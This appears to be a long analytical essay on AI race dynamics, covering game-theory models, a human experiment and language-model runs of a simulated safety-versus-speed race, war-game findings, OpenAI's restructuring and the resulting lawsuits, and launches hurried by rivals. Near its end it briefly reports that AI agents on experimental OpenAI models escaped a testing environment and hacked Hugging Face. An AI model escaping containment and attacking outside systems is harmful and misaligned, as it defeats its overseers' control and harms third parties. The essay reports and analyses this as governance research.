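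The models value second place differently, but in all of them the race slows as second place becomes worth more. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, second place is worth more when enmity between teams is lower. If enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the risk of disaster for a leader with a lead of 0.2 falls from 60% to zero. In Gan's model, making early arrival half as decisive for the prize reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. None of the models can be used to determine whether the second company to build very powerful AI would be ruined or would merely earn somewhat less. People who argue that a safety-minded developer must keep its lead tend to assume the worst, and that assumption gives everyone who shares it a reason to hurry.

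Armstrong and his colleagues find that a race is safest when rivals cannot see each other's progress, while Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes restraint harder. The findings differ because the models make different assumptions about whether firms have time to respond. If each team makes one irrevocable choice, learning that a rival is close can only tempt it to cut corners. If the race goes on for years and firms can speed up when a rival cheats, detecting the cheating early removes most of the reward for it. Developers today train and release models repeatedly, which is closer to the second case, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the lag in detection. If AI systems came to do most of the research and a few weeks decided the outcome, firms might have no time to respond, and Armstrong's model would fit better.

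## What people and language models do in simulated races

The models in the previous section depend on assumptions about how a rival would respond if the leader changed its pace. Researchers can't test these assumptions by experimenting on real developers, but they have put people, and more recently language models, into simulated races.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) is the closest thing to a direct test. Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in research, and 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. The players were 28 years old on average, half were women, and 44% were South African. Each received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5 that depended on play.

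### The rules and one round

Each player ran a company in a race for "technological supremacy" against one anonymous competitor. The instructions did not mention AI.

1. In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. A Safe choice moves the company one step forward, an Unsafe choice one and a half.
2. Each player earns some points, then sees the other's choice, total points, progress and accumulated risk.
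3. After the fifth round, and after every later one, the race ends with a probability of 20%. It lasts nine rounds on average, and nobody knows which round will be the last.
4. The player who has gone further wins a prize of 100 points, worth £2. If they are level, each gets half.
5. The winner may then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance is the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk. Players who tie both face this risk, but a loser never does.

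The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who chose Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

The points for a single round were as follows:

| Your choice | Competitor chooses Safe | Competitor chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The players divide four points in proportion to their speed, and a Safe player loses one point for taking precautions. Suppose you choose Safe and your competitor chooses Unsafe. You take 1 step and your competitor takes 1.5, so you get 1.6 points and keep 0.6 after the deduction. Your competitor gets 2.4 points and is now half a step ahead of you. If you had also chosen Unsafe, you would have earned 2 points and stayed level.

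Unsafe pays 1.4 points more whatever the competitor does, so no single round gives a reason to choose Safe. But 1.4 points are worth less than three pence, and far more depends on who wins the prize and whether they keep it. Fernández Domingos and Han give formulas for the average earnings of players who never change their choice:

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe player against a Safe one | Safe player against an Unsafe one |
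|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At the two higher levels, two cautious players do much better than two reckless ones, and neither would gain by switching to reckless play for the whole race. But a player who always plays Safe is easy to exploit. A single Unsafe move is enough for the opponent to win the whole prize by half a step, and in a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that move carries only a 10% chance of a setback.

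### What the players did

From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 58% of the time on average. The figure was 64% when the maximum risk was 10% and 56% at both 60% and 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing how the first players behaved. Players were no more careful at 90% than at 60%, although the researchers had predicted, in a plan registered in advance, that they would be. A player's general taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice among six coin-flip bets, did not predict Unsafe play, though the researchers had expected it to.

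The findings about rivals come from exploratory analyses, in which researchers look for patterns after seeing the data and are more likely to find some by chance. The clearest pattern is that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their competitor had just done so. The odds were about 2.4 times as high, which would turn an even chance into 70%. Part of this may be because in some pairs both people liked taking risks. In a separate analysis that allowed for differences between pairs in how often they chose Unsafe overall, a competitor's Unsafe move raised the odds by only about a third for a player who had just chosen Safe, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

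The evidence that falling behind makes players take more risks is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each further step behind raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34%, enough to turn an even chance into 57%. This result is barely statistically significant, and it isn't significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first choice of the race. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were instead slightly more likely to choose it again. If one ignores players' previous choices, those in front took slightly more risks, if anything. This is partly because Unsafe moves are faster, so people who like them tend to get ahead.

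The experiment gives some evidence that cautious players become less cautious as they fall behind, but no evidence that players who are already taking risks take more when they are losing.

### What this means for a leader

The leadership claim usually assumes a careful leader and a reckless rival. If position affects carefulness as the experiment suggests, a leader that pulls further ahead puts pressure mainly on rivals that are still careful, and may create the reckless rival that the claim assumes. Even a small effect of this kind could matter. In the invented comparison in the first section, a change of about a third of a percentage point in the rival's risk was enough to reverse the verdict on slowing down.

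A careful developer can also use the finding in its own favour, by arguing that if it fell behind, it might cut corners itself and everyone would lose the benefit of its caution. But to argue this, the developer has to admit that its carefulness depends partly on being in front. The same would then be true of its rival, which might become more careful if it took the lead. It therefore matters less which company leads when carefulness depends more on a company's position in the race than on its character.

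The leader's conduct may also matter more than the size of its lead. In the analysis where being one step further behind raises a player's chance of playing Unsafe from 50% to 57%, an Unsafe move by the competitor raises it from 50% to 65%. A leader that plays Safe gives its rival less to respond to and narrows the gap if the rival plays Unsafe. On average, players responded to each other's moves, whereas the leadership claim describes rivals as carrying on regardless. But these are associations. The researchers did not control anyone's moves or position, so the results don't establish how much restraint by one player would cause the other to show restraint.

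The experiment also doesn't show that competition makes people reckless. Every player had a rival and the same prize to win, so there was no group under less competitive pressure for comparison. The researchers designed the game so that Unsafe pays more in every round, and the 58% is weak evidence of how often companies would choose danger. Strangers playing for a few pounds also have no customers, regulators, colleagues or reputation to consider. Releases that companies hurried out after a rival's launch are better evidence of how companies respond to competition.

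The setback is also very different from the catastrophe in the leadership claim because it never harms the loser, which can make losing attractive. Suppose the maximum risk is 90% and your competitor always plays Unsafe. If you do the same, you tie and earn 6.8 points on average. If you play Safe once and Unsafe from then on, you finish half a step behind, face no risk and keep 16.6 points. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the disaster is shared, so coming second would not protect a developer from it. A winner in the experiment also bears all the risk from its own Unsafe moves, while a real developer, as Gan points out, bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. Real leaders may therefore have less reason to hold back than the players had, and real followers have more reason to worry about what the leader does.

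### Language models in the same game

Researchers also use language models to stand in for people in experiments, which would make races cheap to study if the models behaved as people do. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, August 2026) compared 340 people with seven models under the same rules. Most of the models were light versions rather than their makers' strongest, and each played against a copy of itself.

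Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%. GPT-5.4-nano came close to people at 54%, and three of Google's Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. For five of the models, the study also gives whole-race figures at each level of risk, based on ten races per level. (The figures for people leave out the first round.)

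| Share of Unsafe choices | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

Some of the models played more rigidly than their averages suggest. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe 33% of the time overall, but almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of opening moves into eleven patterns. People used all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 player followed one of two, and 95% of GPT-5-nano players followed one of three.

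GPT-5.4-nano, the language model whose average behavior was closest to people's, still weighed information differently than they did. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each population's next choice and measured how much it relied on each piece of information. For people, the competitor's last move carried 48% of the weight and the gap between the players 14%. For GPT-5.4-nano, the figures were 7% and 33%. The statistical model predicted people's choices only slightly better than a coin toss would.

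These two-player races provide little evidence about falling behind, because when two copies of a rigid model play each other, one rarely pulls ahead. They provide more evidence of how easily a sentence of instructions can change the result. Pham and colleagues told some models that their company's executive had one of six levels of appetite for risk. Moving from the lowest to the highest raised Unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's own appetite for risk, by contrast, had almost no relation to their play. Anyone can therefore make a simulated developer cautious or reckless by rewriting the prompt, and a developer that used such a simulation to predict its rival would mostly be measuring the effect of its own wording.

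It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues checked this in detail only for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. Changing the story around the game shifted its behaviour by up to 34 points when the letter P stood for Safe and Q for Unsafe, but made no difference when the letters were swapped.

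### Races with three to five players

Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five players, using only the two small OpenAI models. With three, four and five players respectively, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of players.

The rules would make such an increase hard to interpret anyway, because adding a competitor lowers the payoff from playing Safe as well as making the race more crowded. The players still divide only four points per round, and each still gives up one point to take precautions. If everyone plays Safe, each player earns a third of a point in a group of three and nothing in a group of four, and loses 0.2 points in a group of five.

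With no instructions about risk, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind. It chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading or tied for the lead, and 33% in last place. But when the prompt described a bold executive, it chose Unsafe 63% of the time in the lead and 50% in last place. Pham and colleagues suspect that leaders chose Unsafe more often under this prompt because Unsafe moves had put them in front, as they do in the human experiment. Position made little difference to GPT-5.4-nano's choices.

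### Role-played races between companies and states

Intelligence Rising is a looser simulation that allows negotiation, spying and war, which the two-player game leaves out. Teams play AI companies and the governments of the United States and China. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what three lead facilitators learned from 43 games between 2020 and 2024. The findings are based on their recollections, with no comparison group, and the designers built the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early.

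In quite a few games, the trailing side attacked the leader to stop it from finishing, often by hacking and sometimes by force. A lead can provoke sabotage as well as haste, and the leadership claim leaves out both. Players in company roles spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was, then cut corners on safety as the end approached.

In almost every game, when a team was about to deploy the most powerful kind of AI, the facilitator explicitly gave it the option to wait. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that no team delayed because of imminent safety concerns, although many players knew about the risks. Several teams often reached that point on the same final turn, so some may have had no lead left to use for safety, but the teams that did have a lead did not use it to wait.

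## OpenAI's restructuring, 2019 to 2026

OpenAI has twice changed its legal form because, it said, it could not otherwise raise enough money. It announced the second change in December 2024 and completed it in October 2025. OpenAI's lawyers defended that change with nearly the full leadership claim, arguing that companies with no commitment to safe AI would overtake OpenAI if it could not raise more capital.

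The idea is older than OpenAI. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote in an email that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Not for Private Gain (2025), a group opposed to the second restructuring, quotes the email in an open letter. Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit, so that it would not have to earn a return for anyone.

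### Two clauses in the Charter

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how artificial general intelligence (AGI) affects society, because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. It also worried that the last stage of development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore promised, in what is now called the stop-and-assist clause, that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

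Together, the clauses amount to a limited version of the leadership claim. They require OpenAI to be near the front, though not necessarily first, but give it no reason to race against a careful developer that is about to succeed, an exception that most versions of the claim lack.

A weakness of the exit is that OpenAI itself decides whether a rival is careful enough. Not for Private Gain called on the authorities to ask whether OpenAI thought that the other frontier companies were not aligned with its mission, and whether humanity would be in danger if one of them built AGI first. A developer that answers yes to both questions should be able to give reasons, and if it answers no, it has little ground for saying that it must stay ahead.

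### The capped-profit company of 2019

By its own later account, OpenAI had raised about $137 million in cash donations, along with free or discounted computing. In 2019, it estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion, more than 70 times its cash donations. That March, OpenAI (2019) announced a new kind of company in *OpenAI LP*, explaining that it would have to spend billions of dollars on computing power and staff, and that it knew of no existing legal structure that would let it raise such sums and still serve its mission. Altman said that October that OpenAI would probably need "more capital than any non-profit has ever raised", according to Vanian (2019) in Fortune, who noted that the charity United Way says it raises $4.6 billion a year.

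The new company could sell stakes to investors and give them to employees, but it limited what each holder could earn. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they had put in, so someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. If that stake earned $3 billion, the other $2 billion would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower limits for later investors.

The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Every investor and employee had to sign an agreement that the Charter came first, even if they lost money. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake, and only members without one could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI also repeated that it would merge with a like-minded organisation to avoid a race, even if investors got nothing.

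The case for this change was fairly strong, because the gap between donations and costs was large and OpenAI kept the powers meant to keep it careful. In the announcement, OpenAI mentioned a competitive race only as something to avoid, if necessary by merging, and didn't warn that rivals would overtake it. Its lawyers added that warning six years later, when they described the events of 2019 to a regulator.

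Those powers proved weaker in practice than on paper. In November 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, but soon reinstated him after nearly all the staff backed him. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* (2025), an article in the newsletter Obsolete, recalls that Altman had threatened to rebuild OpenAI inside Microsoft, its largest backer, and that 90% of the company had signed in support of him. OpenAI's lawyers deny that money motivated the staff. A former employee who had signed told Obsolete that staff were in the middle of selling shares at the time and that "People had millions of dollars on the line". That is one anonymous account, but it shows how equity, which OpenAI had introduced to compete for staff, could weaken the nonprofit control that was meant to take priority.

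### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to turn the capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The new corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would own some of the shares and spend its money on charitable work in health care, education and science.

OpenAI restructured mainly to raise capital (see the first section), but it also gave another reason. It wrote that under the existing structure, the board could not directly consider the interests of the people who would finance the mission. Not for Private Gain replied that the board could consider investors' interests whenever that helped the mission, but could not put them above it. The group suspected that OpenAI wanted to change this limit.

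OpenAI also cited, as a point in its favour, its own part in creating the competition it faced. It wrote that its progress had helped make the field so lively, and that this showed how its "pursuit of leadership in the field can inspire other organizations". But if that pursuit helped create the rivals that OpenAI now needed billions to keep up with, the fourth condition in the first section (that staying ahead must not speed rivals up by more than it gains) becomes harder to meet.

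OpenAI's old structure had not kept investors away so far. The company had just raised $6.6 billion, which Fortune (2024) called the largest venture capital round in history. Anthropic got another $4 billion from Amazon that November, and Musk's company xAI raised about $6 billion in December, according to Oman Observer's *OpenAI outlines new for-profit structure*. Both were already public benefit corporations, and neither raised more in those rounds than OpenAI had under its unusual structure.

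In a court filing that Not for Private Gain quotes, OpenAI said its recent investors had insisted on the right to back out of some of their funding commitments, or get their money back with interest, if the company failed to simplify its capital structure. OpenAI also said that every significant competitor could offer ordinary shares, which attract staff as well as investors.

### Who should be trusted with the lead

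In April 2025, Not for Private Gain published an open letter to Rob Bonta and Kathleen Jennings, the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Both supervise charities in their states. OpenAI is based in California and incorporated in Delaware, so either could have gone to court to block the restructuring. The signatories included former OpenAI employees, law professors and several Nobel laureates, among them the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Joseph Stiglitz.

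The letter starts from OpenAI's legal purpose, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Building AGI is one way to pursue that purpose. Brockman, OpenAI's president, made the same point in 2019 when he said "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". A stronger competitive position therefore helps the charity only if humanity is better off when OpenAI builds AGI before its rivals.

The signatories then asked why anyone should believe that. They cited OpenAI's broken promise to give 20% of its computing power to a safety team, its private lobbying against regulation it publicly supported, its restrictive agreements with departing staff, and reports of hurried safety testing. In their view, OpenAI's most distinctive feature was its nonprofit, which had a legal duty to put humanity first. They argued that the plan, meant to help OpenAI win the race, would remove that duty and therefore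 the best reason to want OpenAI to win.

They also responded to the argument that an American company had to build AGI before a Chinese one, saying that the American company did not have to be OpenAI. The nonprofit could lend its computing power, staff and technology to another American developer or to the government, much as the stop-and-assist clause provides.

This reasoning is hard to fault as a reply to the December 2024 plan, but it doesn't show that OpenAI could do without new capital. Controlling a company far behind the frontier gives a nonprofit little influence, and the signatories granted that competitive position might indirectly support the mission. They compared the plan to a charity for the safe development of nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works. The comparison fits a plan in which the nonprofit gives up all control,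 but it fits less well if the nonprofit gives up only some, as OpenAI proposed next.

### OpenAI's letter to California

On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. In *Evolving OpenAI's structure* (2025), board chair Bret Taylor said the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking with both attorneys general. The company would still become a public benefit corporation and remove its limits on profit. Altman wrote to employees that the limits had made sense when it seemed that one AGI project might dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies".

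Ten days later, OpenAI's lawyers sent Bonta a 13-page letter, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). It answered a separate petition, in which a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations had made many of the same objections as the letter from Not for Private Gain.

The lawyers wrote that without more money in 2019, OpenAI "would be overtaken by far better funded for-profit enterprises" with no commitment to safe and socially beneficial AI. The pressure had grown since then. Musk had raised more than $12 billion for xAI, Meta planned to spend as much as $65 billion in 2025, and Google had committed to spending $75 billion. The lawyers warned that AGI might end up "in the hands of a few powerful individuals and entities".

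They wrote that many investors had "declined to invest" in recent rounds because OpenAI could not offer them traditional equity, and that the investments it did secure were "conditioned on near-term structure changes". They also wrote that if OpenAI could not compete with better-funded businesses, "its ability to ensure beneficial AGI will be compromised".

The passage on rivals compares legal forms and budgets but not safety practices, so it gives no evidence that xAI, Meta or Google would build AGI less carefully. It also omits Anthropic, the competitor with the best-known claim to be careful. The lawyers noted that xAI was a public benefit corporation without a charitable mission. OpenAI was adopting the same legal form, so the difference between the two companies was the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. Five months earlier, OpenAI had planned to end that control, so the lawyers' argument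 supports the critics on this point.

The evidence on investors is more concrete but incomplete. Obsolete pointed out that Bloomberg had called OpenAI's October 2024 round "oversubscribed", meaning that investors offered more than the company wanted, and wrote that this flatly contradicted the letter. Both could be true, since some investors can refuse while others offer too much, but in that case the refusals did not leave the round short of money. OpenAI would have needed to say how much it had failed to raise.

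The conditions on the money OpenAI secured are the best evidence that it had to change something, but they are partly its own doing. By accepting billions on the promise of a new structure, the company made the restructuring much more necessary than before, and could then cite that necessity to the regulator. Not for Private Gain had asked the attorneys general to find out whether the board had formally approved funding on those terms, and what it knew when it did.

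OpenAI's lawyers replied to the critics on several points:

- The petition attacked a plan to end nonprofit control that OpenAI was not pursuing. (It had been pursuing that plan when the coalition wrote, as Obsolete observed.)
- The nonprofit could appoint the new company's directors and remove them at any time, and would have to consent to any sale or change of mission.
- Nobody had diverted the charity's assets to private use, because it had received a fair price for everything it transferred in 2019.
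- A charity may control a business. The Mozilla Foundation has long owned the company that makes the Firefox browser.
- Many of the objections echoed those of competitors, above all Musk. Not for Private Gain answered that none of its signatories worked for a competitor and that it took no money from one.

The main remaining disagreement was over what "control" meant. Managers of the old company had a duty to put the mission above profit, while directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation only have to balance the two. The nonprofit could dismiss directors who balanced them badly, but until then the law would let those directors weigh profit against safety. Obsolete reported that legal scholars could find no case in which a court had held such a corporation liable for neglecting its mission.

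### The settlement of October 2025

In September 2025, the attorneys general met with OpenAI and wrote to its board that the company needed adequate measures to prevent harm before it could turn to benefiting humanity. According to Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?*, they repeated earlier concerns about inappropriate chatbot conversations with children, cited news reports linking similar conversations to recent suicides, and reminded the board that OpenAI's restructuring was subject to review.

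OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October, after accepting 20 requirements in exchange for a promise that neither state would object. California Attorney General Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions ensured "safety will be prioritized" and that the charity's assets would be used for their intended purpose. The table compares the outcome with the two earlier arrangements, based on assessments by Not for Private Gain.

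| Safeguard | Structure of 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Settlement of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | For safety and security decisions only |
| Nonprofit control | Yes, down to management | No | Appoints the directors and approves safety and security decisions |
| Oversight by the attorneys general | Yes | No | Yes, over the nonprofit's powers and the 20 requirements |
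| Independent majority on the board | Yes | No requirement | Yes |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Stop-and-assist promise | Yes | Not by default | Yes, with the rest of the Charter |
| Limits on investors' profits | Yes | No | No |

The most important gain concerns safety. When the company's directors decide a question of safety or security, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. Critics had most feared that directors would weigh the two against each other in this area. A Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can require further precautions or stop a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.

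The states can also monitor OpenAI more closely. Senior executives must be available to meet the attorneys general every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's board must be available twice a year. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before any transaction that narrows the nonprofit's rights.

Not for Private Gain judged the result far better than the first plan but still contrary to the charity's purpose. It regretted that the mission does not come first in other areas where it may conflict with profit, such as lobbying. The two boards had the same members except for one person, so the directors meant to supervise the company were supervising themselves. Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds majority, though no more than a third of the board in any year. OpenAI did not write the stop-and-assist promise into the company's certificate of incorporation, and the group thinks the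 promise would have to be there to be legally binding.

The nonprofit also lost its right to govern AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology had excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could have kept AGI off the market if that was best for humanity. The new agreement gives Microsoft rights to AGI as well.

The financial exchange is harder to judge. The nonprofit received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, but gave up its right to all returns above the limits on what investors and employees could collect. If *K* is the most they could have collected under those limits, the old arrangement would have given the nonprofit everything beyond *K*, whereas the new one gives it about 26% of the total. The old arrangement pays more once total returns exceed *K* / 0.74, or about 1.35 × *K*. OpenAI has not disclosed *K*, and this rough calculation leaves out later share issues. But it shows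 that the nonprofit does better under the new arrangement if OpenAI is moderately successful, and worse if OpenAI makes the extraordinary profits for which it designed the limits.

The nonprofit will also get more shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. *Not for Private Gain* raises the concern that this rewards the nonprofit for speed when caution would serve the public better. The nonprofit's committee also decides whether to stop a model's release.

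### The money came anyway

OpenAI says the resulting structure can raise capital and keep talented staff, and has the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. The claim about capital and staff is true. In March 2026, OpenAI closed a $122 billion funding round at a valuation of $852 billion, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank, according to Tom's Hardware. That is about 18 times the record round of 2024.

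In December 2024, OpenAI proposed ending nonprofit control so that it could raise enough money. It then left much of that control in place and still raised an enormous amount, which counts heavily against the plan. An earlier sign of this came from SoftBank, which had invested $30 billion with the right to take back $10 billion if the restructuring failed. After OpenAI promised to keep the nonprofit in charge, SoftBank's finance chief said that from its point of view "nothing has really changed", as Obsolete reported.

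That remark may mean that investors had never minded nonprofit control and only wanted ordinary shares without a limit on profits. Not for Private Gain had raised this possibility because the court filing cited unfamiliar profit limits as the problem but never explained why removing them meant removing the nonprofit. The remark may also mean that investors thought the control OpenAI had kept was too weak to cost them anything, which was Obsolete's interpretation of the new plan.

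Later events favour the first explanation somewhat. The final terms gave the nonprofit more power over safety than OpenAI's May announcement had promised, and investors still put money in. But they may expect that the committee will never use that power against them. If so, the settlement has not yet shown that a developer can raise the capital and still exercise restraint.

The new funding doesn't show whether OpenAI had to abolish the profit limits, because nobody tried to raise $122 billion from investors whose returns were limited. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman admitted in May 2025 that it would "maybe be easier" to raise money as a "fully normal company", but said that OpenAI did not want to be one. So OpenAI was willing to accept some difficulty in raising money for the sake of its mission. It never published an estimate of how much harder it would have been to raise money with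 higher or simpler limits, so outsiders can't tell whether a milder change would have been enough.

OpenAI didn't show that it would otherwise lose its lead, either. The lawyers didn't say in their letter how large the lead was, how soon it would vanish or how much money would preserve it. Still, it is quite plausible that OpenAI would have fallen behind without tens of billions in new capital, because its rivals were spending far more than donations or a few billion dollars of investment could match, and the cost of computing was rising.

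OpenAI also needed money for purposes other than staying at the frontier. The first goal in Altman's letter to employees was to make OpenAI's services available to all of humanity, which he thought would take hundreds of billions of dollars and perhaps trillions. Demand for ChatGPT far exceeded what the company could supply. A developer that cannot serve every customer loses revenue and market share, and may later lose its place at the frontier, but this reasoning involves more steps and is less certain than the claim that careless rivals will overtake it.

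### Whether the safeguards hold

Elon Musk tried to undo the restructuring in court. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its first years and now owned a competitor. He accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business without his knowledge. He wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion, and asked the court to remove both men and dismantle the for-profit company, according to Ruwitch (2026) of NPR.

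On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a jury in Oakland took two hours to decide that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. She said she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The jury never considered whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit origins (Fortune, 2026), so its verdict does not show whether the restructuring was justified.

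Other critics hoped to use what came out at the trial. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups, asked Bonta that month to reopen the settlement, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026).

The stop-and-assist promise has become less prominent. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, set out five principles for the company in April and did not repeat the promise. He wrote that OpenAI expected periods in which it would have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. That may go too far, since the settlement requires the company to follow the Charter, which was still on OpenAI's website in August. But Altman's version has OpenAI work with a careful rival on a shared problem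 and omits the hardest part of the promise, which is to stop competing with that rival.

The settlement's safety powers faced a harder test in July 2026, when AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Bonta opened an investigation in September and later subpoenaed OpenAI. On 16 November, he sued the company and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation.

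California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face that its agents had escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. Bonta's office counts at least 80 cyber incidents, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. The state wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI surrender any profits from the alleged practices, the Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

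No court has tested these allegations. California brought the case under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to any business, rather than under its power over charities. But the case bears directly on the 2025 settlement. The critics had most valued the power to halt a release, which cannot prevent harm that a model does before release. The committee's wider duty to oversee development does cover testing, and if the state is right, that oversight failed within nine months of the settlement.

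*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes Bonta blaming a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". Growth and rapid development are what OpenAI had told him it needed capital for. OpenAI says it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports on the attack. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, also said the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. That complaint may be fair, but it is awkward for OpenAI, which asked for a new legal form so that less careful developers would not overtake it.

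## Releases hurried by a rival's launch, 2022 to 2025

Between 2022 and 2025, journalists reported several launches that AI companies seem to have hurried because of a competitor. Discussions of these launches often fail to distinguish three possible effects of competition. A company under pressure might release a finished model earlier than planned, test it less before release, or train its next model sooner. Releasing a finished chatbot a few months early may do little harm in itself. Training the next model sooner matters more to the leadership claim, because it brings forward the systems that could cause a catastrophe.

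### The Claude that Anthropic kept back

Anthropic trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, according to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It began deploying Claude in March 2023, when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Perrigo's 2024 TIME profile, *Inside Anthropic*, adds that Amodei wanted to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems.

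OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months after Amodei's decision, and the race began anyway. Perrigo thinks waiting probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told him he suspected that waiting was the right thing to do, but said it was "not totally clear-cut". In a February 2026 podcast interview reported by NDTV, Amodei said that the world had probably "gained a few months" and Anthropic had probably "ceded the lead on consumer AI".

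This episode supports the leadership claim better than any other from these years, because a cautious developer held back and a rival took the market within months. Anthropic lost customers and revenue, but it kept its place at the frontier. In March 2024 it released Claude 3, by some measures the most capable model then available to the public. A June 2026 Reuters report in Inside Retail says that Anthropic spent about three years catching up with OpenAI, and that the companies' positions had reversed after Anthropic updated its coding tool in late 2025. A similar recovery may be harder now because of training costs. Amodei estimated that Claude 3 cost between $30 million and $300 million to train, and he expected later generations to cost $1 billion and then perhaps $10 billion.

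By holding Claude back in the late summer of 2022, Anthropic could have delayed the public race by about three months at most, assuming a release would have provoked rivals as ChatGPT's did. OpenAI was already developing GPT-4 and kept working on it during the wait.

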